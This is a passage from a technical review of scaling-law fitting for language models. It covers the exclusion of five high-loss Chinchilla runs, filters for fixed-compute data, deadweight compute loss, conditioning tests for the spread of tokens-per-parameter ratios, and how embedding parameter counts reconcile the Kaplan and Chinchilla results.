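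Agreement with that law is a weak test of quality, because its published constants came from an optimiser that stopped too early. A more stable fit is also not necessarily more accurate. Checkpoints from one run share the same random starting point and much of the same data, so 20 of them carry far less information than 20 separate runs. Resampling them as independent points makes the confidence interval too narrow. Readers can spot this problem by comparing the number of data points with the number of runs. They can spot bias from the learning-rate schedule by checking whether early checkpoints have higher loss than finished runs of the same size and length.

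### Badly tuned learning rates

The best learning rate depends on model size. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it was 0.001 for models with 1 billion parameters and 0.004 for models with 12 million. A team that trains at several rates has to decide which runs to keep, and it has good reason to keep only the best, since the scaling law should describe well-trained models.

The team compared five selections of runs: those at the best learning rate for each combination of size and data, all runs at 0.001, all at 0.002, all at 0.004, and every run. The fitted laws differed widely. The runs at 0.001 gave the smallest fitting error, and the runs at 0.004 gave the law closest to the published Chinchilla law. The team was surprised that using every run gave nearly the same law as using only the best ones. Poor tuning may have raised the loss by a similar amount at every size, which would mainly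 increase the fitted constant E.

Li and colleagues recommend a fixed learning rate, or one that follows a formula in model size, because choosing the best rate for each model gave a less stable fit. They suspect that the rates they tried were too far apart, so that some models came closer to their true optimum than others, but they lacked the resources to test this. Their recommendation can bias the fit, however, even when the curve is smooth. A rate that suits the largest model raises the losses of the smallest ones and makes the curve too steep, while a rate that suits the smallest makes it too flat.

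Keeping only the best run also introduces a bias, though a smaller one. The lowest loss among four equally good runs is on average about 1.03σ below their true mean, compared with about 0.56σ for two runs. If a team tries four learning rates on its small models and two on its large ones, the small models look slightly too good and the fitted curve is too flat. Readers can detect this if they know how many learning rates were tried at each size. If the best learning rate is at the edge of the range tested, the run was probably still badly tuned.

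### Points far from the optimum

The remaining reason for dropping a run is that it lies far from the minimum of its fixed-compute curve. This matters mainly for Approach 2, which fits a parabola to each curve. A parabola describes the true curve well only near its minimum, so distant runs can shift the estimated minimum. A direct fit of the loss law doesn't have this problem, and runs with unusual tokens-per-parameter ratios can be among the most useful for it because they help separate A from B.

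Czech and colleagues built a filter for fixed-compute data and applied it to six sets of experiments, including those from Chinchilla and Llama 3. It works in four steps:

1. **Duplicates.** If several runs at one budget have the same model size, the filter keeps the one whose 6ND is closest to the nominal budget, and uses the lower loss to break ties. It treats nearly identical sizes in the same way. It then removes any budget with fewer than six runs.
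2. **Off-centre points.** The filter fits a parabola to each budget and measures the distance from its minimum to the nearer end of the data. It removes runs more than 2.5 times that distance from the minimum. It also fits a flexible curve through the neighbouring runs and removes individual runs that lie far from it.
3. **Weak curvature.** The filter removes a whole budget if its parabola opens downwards, or if the 95 percent confidence interval for its curvature includes zero.
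4. **Too few points.** It removes any budget that now has fewer than six runs.

Suppose the minimum at one budget is at 1 billion parameters and the models range from 400 million to 25 billion. The nearer end of that range is 0.4 orders of magnitude from the minimum, so the window extends one order of magnitude in each direction and the filter drops models above 10 billion parameters.

The filter follows fixed rules, so anyone with the data can repeat it, but it uses the loss to decide which runs to drop. The off-centre step places its window around the minimum of a parabola fitted to unfiltered data, and that minimum is the estimate the step is meant to correct. All 28 runs that the flexible curve flagged were at an end of their fixed-compute curves, where a departure from the curve is hard to distinguish from noise.

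The curvature step probably removes large budgets more often than small ones. Under the loss law, the curvature at the minimum, with respect to the natural logarithm of model size, equals αβ times the part of the loss above E, which shrinks as compute grows. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the curvature falls by a factor of about three across the budgets in the Chinchilla study. Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence in most of the experiments that the noise changes with the budget. Noise of the same size hides the minimum more easily at large budgets, which have a lot of leverage over the allocation exponent. A list of the removed budgets would show whether this happened.

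### Deadweight compute loss as a measure

Czech and colleagues judged their filter by deadweight compute loss, the share of a budget that a wrong split wastes. They used a reference loss law to calculate the loss at the recommended split and the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best split.

The loss law gives a simple formula. With the best split, the loss is E + K/C^γ, where K is a constant and γ = αβ/(α+β). If a wrong split makes the part above E larger by a fraction ε, the wasted share is

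1 − (1 + ε)^(−1/γ)

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, γ is about 0.178, so a 1 percent increase in the reducible loss is equivalent to wasting 5.4 percent of the compute.

Before filtering, Approach 2 on the Chinchilla data gave a deadweight loss of 37.9 percent at 5.8×10^23 FLOP. The off-centre and curvature steps reduced it to 12.5 percent. Using the same constants, these figures correspond to models about 3.2 and 1.85 times too large or too small. The differences in loss are only about 0.014 and 0.004, close to the 0.01 accuracy with which Besiroglu and colleagues read individual losses from the figure. For Llama 3, filtering reduced the deadweight loss from 6.5 percent to a negligible amount.

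The reference law, however, is itself a curve that Czech and colleagues fitted directly to the unfiltered data. Because it stays fixed, filtering cannot improve the score by changing the reference. But the fall from 37.9 to 12.5 percent shows only that the filtered parabolas agree better with a direct fit to all the runs. If that fit is wrong, they may not be more accurate.

Whether agreement with the direct fit is a good sign depends on why the removed runs were unusual. The direct fit should handle off-centre runs well, because they are legitimate data for it. Runs with faulty losses would distort the direct fit too, so agreement with it would then be a poor sign. The direct fit also varies between studies. Czech and colleagues obtained an allocation exponent between 0.557 and 0.567 from 217 Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOP, while Besiroglu and colleagues obtained 0.51 from 240 runs, using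 a different fitting objective. Extrapolated from the middle of the data to 5.8×10^23 FLOP, a difference of 0.05 changes the recommended model size by a factor of about 1.5, which is not much smaller than the error that remains after filtering.

Deadweight loss also cannot be negative, so when two methods are unbiased but noisy, it counts the difference between their answers as waste. The team also ran simulations in which they knew the true law. With a law like that of Llama 3 and sampling that drifted to three times the best token count, Approach 2 wasted only 0.2 percent of the budget. Czech and colleagues take the gap between 0.2 and 6.5 percent as a sign that the real experiments had worse sampling problems than the simulated ones. Error in the reference law could also explain some of the gap.

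The simulations support the reason for the filter, since off-centre sampling biased the parabolas even without noise, but the size of the improvement is less certain. Training the recommended models would be a more direct check, which Lovelace and colleagues did for their own law. With 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP, the recommended model size was 700 million parameters under the Chinchilla law, 950 million under the effective-data law and 2.2 billion under their own. The trained models reached perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7 respectively (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better).

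## Five runs in the Chinchilla data: a worked example

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the Chinchilla runs and fitted the loss law to 240 of them. They also published a fit to all 245, so readers can calculate how excluding the five runs changed the predictions. At 10^20 FLOP, in the middle of the data, the two fits give nearly the same optimal model. At 10^26 FLOP, the optimal ratio is 16 tokens per parameter under the 240-run fit and 3 under the 245-run fit.

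### The excluded runs

The five runs lie in one column of the scatter plot, at about 10^19 FLOP. Their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of models with similar compute, and each run had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, the lowest ratios in the dataset. At this compute, a ratio below 0.4 means that each model had at least about 2 billion parameters and was trained on at most about 820 million tokens.

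Besiroglu and colleagues dropped the runs because the loss law was hard to fit to them, and wrote that they did not know why the losses were so high. In an appendix, they repeated their main tests with all 245 runs and judged that their conclusions held, though the estimates became more uncertain.

That judgement is correct for the paper's original question, whether the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues fit the data. In the revised version, the chi-squared test of those constants gives a p-value of 6×10^−50 with all 245 runs. The advice on how to split a compute budget is much less stable.

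Besiroglu and colleagues describe the exclusion in two ways. Their main text starts from the high losses, while the appendix identifies the runs as the five with the lowest ratio of tokens to parameters. The appendix gives the better rule, because it uses only N and D and anyone with the dataset can apply it. But the high losses drew attention to these runs, and only the losses explain why the cut-off falls after five.

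### Two sets of constants

The table gives both fits, with standard errors in brackets, and the original estimates. The last two rows compare the allocation exponent a = β/(α+β), calculated from the listed exponents, with the value that Besiroglu and colleagues reported.

| Constant | 240 runs | 245 runs | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 482.01 (124.58) | 463.3 (145.0) | 406.4 |
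| α | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) | 0.339 |
| B | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) | 12,530 (61,650) | 410.7 |
| β | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) | 0.285 |
| E | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) | 1.693 |
| a, calculated | 0.513 | 0.567 | 0.457 |
| a, printed | 0.512 (0.018) | 0.512 (0.032) | 0.454 |

Including the five runs barely changes the model-size term, but it raises the data exponent β by 0.086, more than four times the standard error of β in the 240-run fit. It also raises the floor E. High losses at very low token counts make the fitted data penalty steeper, so the penalty shrinks faster as D grows, and the fit needs a higher floor to match the losses of the long runs.

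The sixfold rise in B means little by itself because the change in β largely offsets it. For a run of 1 billion tokens, the data penalty B/D^β is 1.06 with the 240-run constants and 1.07 with the 245-run constants.

These constants may be averages over bootstrap samples. Jones listed the bootstrap values alongside a direct fit to the 240 runs, which has slightly different values of A and B. Averaging B and β separately can produce a curve unlike any of the fitted ones. Suppose one bootstrap sample gives β = 0.3 and B = 501, and another gives β = 0.5 and B = 31,623. Both give a data penalty of 1.0 for a run of 1 billion tokens, but the averages, β = 0.4 and B = 16,062, give 4.0.

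The constants in the table show no sign of this distortion. The two columns' data penalties at 1 billion tokens agree to within 1 percent, and their model-size penalties at 1 billion parameters are both about 0.36. Averaging the logarithm of B, instead of B itself, would avoid the problem, and Besiroglu and colleagues used logarithms in their bootstrap. The calculations below treat each column as one curve.

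### Working out the predictions

The formula for the compute-optimal model size is easier to use in two parts:

G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

N* = G · (C/6)^a

The number of tokens is D* = C/(6N*). For the 245-run fit and Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP, the working is:

1. αA = 0.345 × 463.3 = 159.8 and βB = 0.452 × 12,530 = 5,663.6, so αA/(βB) = 0.02822.
2. α + β = 0.797, so G = 0.02822^(1/0.797) = 0.01138 and a = 0.452/0.797 = 0.5671.
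3. C/6 = 9.6×10^22, and (9.6×10^22)^0.5671 = 1.081×10^13. Multiplying by G gives N* = 1.23×10^11, or 123 billion parameters.
4. D* = 9.6×10^22 / 1.23×10^11 = 7.8×10^11 tokens, so D*/N* = 6.3.

The same steps give G = 0.1196 and a = 0.5126 with the 240-run constants, and G = 1.298 and a = 0.4567 with the original constants.

| Budget (FLOP) | Fit | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
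| 10^20 | 240 runs | 0.85 billion | 20 billion | 23 |
| 10^20 | 245 runs | 0.91 billion | 18 billion | 20 |
| 10^20 | Original | 0.78 billion | 21 billion | 27 |
| 5.76×10^23 | 240 runs | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| 5.76×10^23 | 245 runs | 123 billion | 0.78 trillion | 6.3 |
| 5.76×10^23 | Original | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 58 |
| 10^26 | 240 runs | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 16 |
| 10^26 | 245 runs | 2.3 trillion | 7.3 trillion | 3.2 |
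| 10^26 | Original | 0.43 trillion | 39 trillion | 90 |

The three fits nearly agree at 10^20 FLOP but diverge as compute grows, because the ratio D*/N* scales as C^(1−2a) and each fit has a different value of a. With each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio falls by 6 percent under the 240-run fit, falls by 27 percent under the 245-run fit, and rises by 22 percent under the original constants.

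Rounding the exponents also changes the extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded them to 0.34 and 0.28 in their text. With those values, the original fit gives 93 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget instead of 58, and a model of 32 billion parameters instead of the 40 billion they recommended. Besiroglu and colleagues traced most of the poor fit of the published constants to this rounding.

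Besiroglu and colleagues use the 240-run fit to give a range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more. The 245-run prediction of 3.2 is just below that range and is less certain. The 245-run fit has a standard error of 0.032 for a, which, carried over the six orders of magnitude from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, gives an 80 percent interval of roughly 1 to 10 tokens per parameter. This interval is somewhat too narrow because it ignores uncertainty at 10^20 FLOP, but it is enough to show that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter fits poorly with the 245-run constants at this scale.

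### Two discrepancies in the appendix

Besiroglu and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the fit to all 245 runs was consistent with the 20-token rule. Two numbers in their appendix seem to support this, but neither matches the exponents reported beside it.

One is the allocation exponent, printed as a = 0.512 for 245 runs, although α = 0.345 and β = 0.452 give 0.567. Averaging over bootstrap samples cannot explain the gap, because with these standard errors the average of the ratio differs from the ratio of the averages by only about 0.002. The printed standard error, 0.032, matches what the errors of α and β imply if they are independent. The most likely explanation is that 0.512 came from the 240-run table, where it is correct.

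The other is the statement that 25.6 tokens per parameter is optimal when the fit includes all 245 runs. Besiroglu and colleagues do not name a compute budget, and the optimal ratio under that fit depends heavily on the budget. The constants in the table give 25.6 at about 1.8×10^19 FLOP, near the bottom of the experimental range, and 6.3 at Gopher's budget. The 25.6 figure may be correct for a small run, but it does not support the 20-token rule at the scale where Hoffmann and colleagues applied it.

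### Other fits to the same data

Czech and colleagues fitted 217 runs below 10^21 FLOP and estimated values of a between 0.557 and 0.567. Their fits predict an optimum of 6 to 8 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget and 3 to 4 at 10^26 FLOP, close to the predictions of the 245-run fit.

The agreement is hard to interpret because Czech and colleagues do not say whether their 217 runs include the five. The five runs used about 10^19 FLOP, so the cut-off at 10^21 FLOP would not have removed them. If the 217 runs include them, the agreement is unsurprising and does not independently support the 245-run fit. If not, then dropping the runs that used the most compute or changing the objective moved the exponent by as much as the five runs did, and the 240-run fit would be fragile for a reason unrelated to the five.

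Schaeffer and colleagues probably left the five runs out. With the listed model sizes, their best ratio fell by 1.25 for each tenfold increase in compute. Between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP, the average fall per tenfold increase is 1.1 under the 240-run fit and 2.9 under the 245-run fit, so their result is much closer to the fit without the five runs. Their conclusion that the Chinchilla advice is robust to errors in parameter counts therefore seems to depend on leaving those runs out.

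### The cost of the wrong split at 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the 240-run fit is correct, and a laboratory uses 10^26 FLOP with the split that the 245-run fit recommends. The table shows the resulting penalties, calculated with the 240-run constants.

| Split | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 trillion parameters, 16 trillion tokens | 0.0321 | 0.0306 | 1.8799 |
| 2.3 trillion parameters, 7.3 trillion tokens | 0.0242 | 0.0411 | 1.8826 |

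The wrong split raises the loss by 0.0027, or 0.14 percent, which would be invisible on most plots. But it raises the part above the floor by 4.25 percent, and that part shrinks only as C^(−0.178). The deadweight compute loss is therefore

1 − 1.0425^(−1/0.178) ≈ 0.21

The laboratory could have reached the same loss with 79 percent of the compute. It wasted 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about 36 times the compute used to train Gopher. That much compute would cost about $12 million at the prices Czech and colleagues assumed for Llama 3.

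If the 245-run fit is correct and the laboratory uses the model size from the 240-run fit, it wastes a similar amount, 22 percent. A laboratory that cannot decide between the fits can choose a size halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, about 1.5 trillion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. This wastes about 6 percent under either fit, because the waste grows roughly with the square of the logarithmic error in model size.

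Excluding the five runs matters more for loss forecasts. At 10^26 FLOP, the 240-run fit predicts a best loss of 1.88 and the 245-run fit predicts 1.93. That gap is 20 times the increase caused by the wrong split. The 240-run prediction is even below the 245-run fit's floor of 1.89, the lowest loss that fit allows at any scale. The standard error of that floor is 0.04, though, so the conflict between the two fits is less clear than it looks from the point estimates.

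The two fits also differ on models that developers train for longer than is compute-optimal because a smaller model is cheaper to serve. In their summary for Epoch AI, Besiroglu and colleagues call Approach 3 the most useful of the three methods partly because it covers this case. For a model with 70 billion parameters, extending training from 1.4 trillion to 14 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.043 under the 240-run fit and by 0.026 under the 245-run fit. Excluding the five runs therefore raises the predicted benefit of the extra training by more than half.

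### Why five runs can move the curve

Five runs are 2 percent of the data, and the fitting method should limit the effect of outliers. Like Hoffmann and colleagues, Besiroglu and colleagues minimised the Huber loss of the difference between predicted and observed log loss. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for errors above a threshold, here 0.001, or about 0.1 percent of the loss. Above the threshold, a larger error doesn't increase a run's influence, so a run 50 percent above the curve affects the fit no more than a run 1 percent above it at the same N and D.

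The method does not limit the influence that comes from a run's position. To measure this for β, let D₀ be a token count in the middle of the data and write the data penalty as P·(D/D₀)^(−β), where P is the penalty at D₀. If P stays fixed, the effect of β on the predicted log loss is

∂ log L / ∂β = −s · ln(D/D₀)

Here s is the share of the predicted loss that comes from the data penalty. A run has high leverage over β if it is far from the middle of the data and its s is large.

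On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the recovered runs' token counts is about 9 billion. The shortest run length in the data is 245 million tokens. At 10^19 FLOP, a run of that length would train a model with 6.8 billion parameters, and the data penalty would be 47 percent of its loss under the 240-run fit. Raising β by 0.01 raises its predicted loss by 1.7 percent. The longest run is equally far from the midpoint, but the same change lowers its predicted loss by only 0.2 percent because the data penalty is about 6 percent of its loss. For a run of 820 million tokens at the cut-off of 0.4 tokens per parameter, the change raises predicted loss by 0.8 percent, which is four times the size of the effect on the longest run.

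The bootstrap results show the same leverage. When Besiroglu and colleagues included the five runs, the standard error of β rose from 0.02 to 0.054, even though the dataset was larger. The number of copies of the five runs varies between bootstrap samples, and β varies with it. Only about 0.6 percent of the samples would contain none of them.

### Misfits or evidence against the law

Random faults, such as hardware failures, are unlikely to have caused the high losses. If random faults had affected five of the 245 runs, the chance that those were exactly the five with the lowest ratios would be about one in 7 billion. Something about training a large model on very little text must have caused the high losses.

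One possible reason is the training set-up. In a comparison at 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues used batches of 0.5 million tokens. If the five runs used the same batch size, a run of 820 million tokens had about 1,600 parameter updates, and a run of 245 million tokens had about 490. After so few updates, a large model may still be in the unsettled early stage of training. If so, the losses are a poor guide to how well-trained models behave, and leaving the runs out is reasonable.

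The other possibility is that the runs were sound and the law is wrong for them. Hoffmann and colleagues justified keeping the model-size and data penalties separate by arguing that how fast training converges should not depend on the number of parameters. If larger models need more tokens to reach the same data penalty, the law will underestimate the loss of large models trained on little data, which is the pattern in the five runs. A weaker form of this effect could be present in some of the remaining 240 runs. Dropping the five would then hide a flaw in the law and make the confidence intervals too narrow.

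Even so, this argument is not a reason to prefer the 245-run constants. They come from the same law, which still describes the five runs poorly after the refit. The 240-run fit predicts that a run of 245 million tokens at 10^19 FLOP will have a loss 29 percent above that of the best model at that budget. The 245-run fit predicts 40 percent, but the observed excess was as high as 70 percent. If the law fails at such low ratios, including the runs distorts the curve at other ratios without making it accurate at these. Including them makes sense only if the law holds at every ratio and the losses are right, and in that case the 240-run fit should have predicted those losses much better than it did.

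Results from the other methods also support leaving the runs out. Runs with very high losses cannot affect Approach 1, which gave a = 0.50. Approach 2 gave 0.49, with a bootstrap interval of 0.462 to 0.534. Repeating it on web text and computer code gave 0.50 and 0.53. All four estimates are closer to 0.513 than to 0.567. Hoffmann and colleagues also observed that the best model size grew more slowly at high budgets than a single power law implies, whereas the 245-run fit makes it grow faster. When they raised the Huber threshold, which gives outliers more influence, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted the larger runs badly.

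The 240-run fit is therefore the better choice for planning a run near the compute-optimal split, but its standard errors are probably too small because their calculation treats the law as exact. Training similar models again with smaller batches, at 2 to 7 billion parameters and fewer than a billion tokens, would test more directly why the five runs' losses were so far above the curve. If the new losses fell close to the curve, the original set-up caused the gap. If they stayed far above it, the law would need a term that links model size and data. At the prices Czech and colleagues assumed, five runs of 10^19 FLOP would cost about $30 in compute.

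## How the range of model sizes and token counts changes the fit

A team that trains only small models, or trains every model on about 20 tokens per parameter, leaves larger models or other ratios out of its fit. Nobody lists these missing runs as exclusions, but their absence can change the predicted optimum a lot.

### Filtering three datasets

Li and colleagues imitated such choices on the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs, on their own models, and on the runs from *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), which studied why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed. Li and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla loss law to each full set and then to four subsets: models of up to about 100 million parameters, models of up to 400 million, runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and runs with at least 22. The last two cutoffs are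 just below and just above the rule-of-thumb value of 20.

Above 10^22 FLOP, fits to the low-ratio runs gave an optimum below 18 tokens per parameter, and fits to the high-ratio runs gave one above 22. A laboratory that already believes the best ratio is low, and trains only low-ratio models, is therefore likely to get a fit that supports its belief.

Removing the largest models also shifted the optimum strongly. The table shows how many orders of magnitude in model size each filter leaves.

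| Dataset | All models | Up to 400 million | Up to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered Chinchilla runs | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Porian and colleagues | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

In the Chinchilla data, the stricter filter leaves only models with 57 to 100 million parameters. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the model-size penalty A/N^α falls from 0.97 to 0.80 over that range, whereas it falls to 0.14 over the full data. A fit with a higher floor E and a steeper exponent α would match this narrow range almost as well but give very different optima for large models.

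The effect of the ratio filters is harder to explain. Approach 2 can find a minimum only near the trained models, but a direct fit of the loss law can put the optimum at any ratio. Selecting runs by N and D does not bias the fit of a correct law, so the shifts in the optimum must come from noise, an imperfect law, or both. In the Chinchilla data, the five high-loss runs have the lowest ratios and pull the optimum towards fewer tokens per parameter. The low-ratio filter keeps these runs, and the high-ratio filter removes them.

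### Why one ratio is not enough

The extreme case is a study in which every run has the same tokens-per-parameter ratio k, so that D = kN. The loss law then becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

Both penalties now depend on model size alone, and they shrink together as N grows. If α and β are equal, they merge into a single term:

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs determine the sum A + B/k^α, but any pair of A and B with the same sum fits them equally well.

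Suppose α = β = 0.35 and every run has 20 tokens per parameter. One analyst obtains A = 500 and B = 1,000, and another obtains A = 150 and B = 2,000. The sum A + B/20^0.35 is 850 for the first and 851 for the second, so their predicted losses for a model with 100 million parameters differ by less than 0.001. If the same model were trained on 2 tokens per parameter, their predictions would differ by 0.7. With equal exponents, the optimal number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α), which is 7 for the first analyst and about 1,600 for the second.

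In practice α and β differ slightly, which separates the two penalties a little. Kricheli and colleagues measured how small this separation is using the fit's condition number, which compares the combination of A and B that the runs determine best with the one they determine worst. A condition number of 100 means that the worst combination has ten times the standard error of the best, when both are measured on the same scale. A fit with a very high condition number is ill-conditioned, meaning that very different parameter values match the data almost equally well.

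Kricheli and colleagues proved that, for runs at one ratio, the condition number grows as the inverse square of the gap between α and β. Using the exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.34 and 0.28, they calculated a condition number between 1,000 and 10,000 for their own model sizes. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has a gap of only 0.018, which would raise the condition number roughly tenfold. Kricheli and colleagues also calculated that, at a single ratio, the confidence interval for A is about 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient.

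Changing the fitting objective does not solve the problem, because the problem comes from the model sizes and token counts of the runs. Adding runs at the same ratio of tokens to parameters reduces all the standard errors, but the least precisely estimated combination of coefficients stays just as imprecise relative to the most precisely estimated one. A single-ratio study can still forecast the loss of larger models trained at that ratio, because the forecast needs only the combined coefficient, but it cannot support a claim about how to divide compute between parameters and tokens.

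Kricheli and colleagues show that even with several ratios, A and B remain inseparable if D^β is proportional to N^α across the runs. Compute-optimal models meet this condition because they satisfy αA/N^α = βB/D^β. A laboratory that trained only compute-optimal models would therefore learn very little about what the best split is.

### A test for the spread of ratios

Training models of the same size at different ratios of tokens to parameters solves this problem. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters has a model-size penalty of 0.36 at any ratio. Its data penalty is 1.06 at 1 token per parameter, 0.36 at 20 and 0.15 at 200. Because only the data penalty changes, the fit can separate it from the model-size penalty.

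Kricheli and colleagues turned this into a test that a team can run before training anything. It needs the planned ratios, a rough value of β, and a target for the condition number, κ. For each ratio k, let x = k^(−β), the factor by which the ratio scales the data penalty at a fixed model size. Then calculate

V = mean(x²) − (mean(x))²

τ = (1 + mean(x²))² / κ

V is the variance of x, and the design passes if V is at least the threshold τ. The table shows two designs with β = 0.28 and κ = 100.

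| Quantity | Ratios 20 and 200 | Ratios 1 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of x | 0.432 and 0.227 | 1 and 0.227 |
| Mean of x² | 0.119 | 0.526 |
| V | 0.0105 | 0.149 |
| τ | 0.0125 | 0.0233 |
| V/τ | 0.84 | 6.4 |

The first design narrowly fails and the second passes easily. If the lower ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, the higher one must be at least 13.4 times as large, or about 270. If the lower ratio is 1, the higher one only needs to be 4.5 times as large.

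Part of that difference comes from the units. Ratios of 1 and 10 have the same tenfold spread as ratios of 20 and 200, but they get a passing score of 2.1. Kricheli and colleagues acknowledge that, for a given spread, lowering both ratios improves the condition number without making the estimate of A more precise. The 200-fold spread of the second design is therefore better evidence of its quality than the score of 6.4.

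The test is also approximate. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail it with a score of 0.48, but they meet the target on the exact condition number, which is 80 for the model sizes that Kricheli and colleagues used. Ratios of 1 and 5 pass, although their exact condition number is 148. Across 432 designs with two ratios, the exact number ranged from 0.06 to 3.4 times the approximate one. The exact number can be calculated from just the planned runs and guesses at α and β, so Kricheli and colleagues recommend using the test as a first screen and deciding by the exact value.

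Their recipe puts half the runs at each end of the chosen range of tokens per parameter, with model sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Intermediate ratios usually lower the score, but they help check whether the law has the right shape. Extending the range to lower ratios takes the least compute, because training a model at 200 tokens per parameter takes 200 times as much compute as training the same model at 1. This only helps up to a point, because the loss law fits the Chinchilla runs with the lowest ratios worst.

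The test helps explain the effect of one of the two ratio filters. The recovered Chinchilla runs have ratios from 0.036 to 341, and keeping only those above 22 reduces the spread from about 9,500-fold to 16-fold. Runs at the two ends of that narrower range score 1.04 by themselves, and the runs between them lower the score, so the filtered set probably fails the test. Keeping only the runs below 18 leaves a 500-fold spread, so the shift there is more likely to come from a law that fits badly at very low ratios than from ill-conditioning.

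### Experiments with small models

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters to compare two layouts of training runs. In the first, they trained each of ten model sizes at 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. In the second, they used the same ten sizes, each with 12 token counts between about 10 million and 276 million, so the ratios ran from roughly 0.2 to 55. They fitted four scaling laws to each layout on five text collections, then used the fits to predict the losses of models outside both layouts.

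The fan explained 98.5 percent of the variance in loss on its own training runs, compared with 95.3 percent for the grid. But on the new models, the grid explained 93.2 percent and the fan 83.7 percent. The grid had the smaller error in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons.

The 1,500 comparisons come from 30 repeated fits, with different random starting points, for each of 50 combinations of text, law and training stage, so they are not independent. The grid had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations, which is still a strong result for models of this size. Some of the advantage came from the choice of new models. The grid had the lower error in 72.1 percent of comparisons on models that continued the fan to larger sizes and ratios, and in 98.7 percent on models that extended the grid.

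Better predictions of the loss did not lead to a credible estimate of the optimum. For the fits to Wikipedia text, the allocation exponent was 0.36 with the fan and 0.68 with the grid. With 100,000 times more compute, the best model would be 63 times larger under the first exponent and 2,500 times larger under the second. The grid's fit also put the floor E at zero, the lowest value allowed, which is implausible for real text.

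The evidence from other teams' models is weaker. Kricheli and colleagues drew subsets of equal size from ten public releases of training results, some spread over a two-dimensional area and some restricted to a few ratios. With a target of 100, the spread-out subsets predicted better in 50 percent of the comparisons, the same as chance. Among releases with models of 1 billion parameters or more, no subset of the fully trained runs passed the test, so the comparison has not been made at that scale. The proof that spread-out runs predict better covers only designs with a single ratio. For several ratios, the team relies on experiments and acknowledges that the ill-conditioning does not fully explain those results.

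### An audit of published designs

Kricheli and colleagues then applied the test to published studies. Of 206 candidates, 24 fitted a law in both model size and tokens and described their runs well enough to check. With a target of 100, 11 passed and 13 failed, including three that used only one ratio.

The Chinchilla design passed with a score of 5.55, and the data-repetition study by Muennighoff and colleagues scored 5.76. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small language models, fitted a law to ratios of 10 to 60, and their design scored 0.30. Bhagia and colleagues built a set of models at ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 to forecast benchmark results, and it scored 0.47. That set covers the same range as the failing example above, and its two middle ratios lower the score further.

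Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues take this to mean that the division between model size and data is poorly determined, but that the fit as a whole may still be usable. Passing doesn't guarantee precise estimates either, since the Chinchilla design passes comfortably, yet the standard error of B in the 240-run fit is 62 percent of its value.

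### Counting parameters in small models

Two later studies independently investigated the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams, which makes it a good test of how much the range matters. Kaplan and colleagues first obtained an allocation exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 after correcting for batches that were too large for small models. Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.50.

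Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of both model size and compute. The table grows in proportion to the width of the network, and the rest of the network grows roughly with the cube of the width, because larger models also have more layers. If N is the number of parameters outside the table, the total is therefore about

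N + ω·N^(1/3)

Pearce and Song estimated ω ≈ 47,500 from the model sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues listed. They used the total parameter count, including embeddings, in the model-size penalty of the Chinchilla law, but kept compute as 6ND with embeddings excluded from N. They then solved for the best N at each budget. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the best N follows a curve instead of a straight line, so the exponent depends on where the analyst measures it. The table gives the slope at five sizes, calculated from their formula with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

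| Parameters outside the embedding table | Embedding share of the total | Local allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

The underlying scaling law is the same in every row, and its exponent is 0.51 at every model size when all parameters are counted. Leaving the embedding table out of the count understates the size of small models most, which steepens the line fitted through the optimal model sizes.

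Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across the range that Kaplan's team had used, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted one power law to the best of them. The exponent was 0.78 with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants, both close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's team reported. The match may be partly luck, because the simulation applies the Chinchilla law to models about 100 times smaller than any in the recovered data, even with their embeddings counted.

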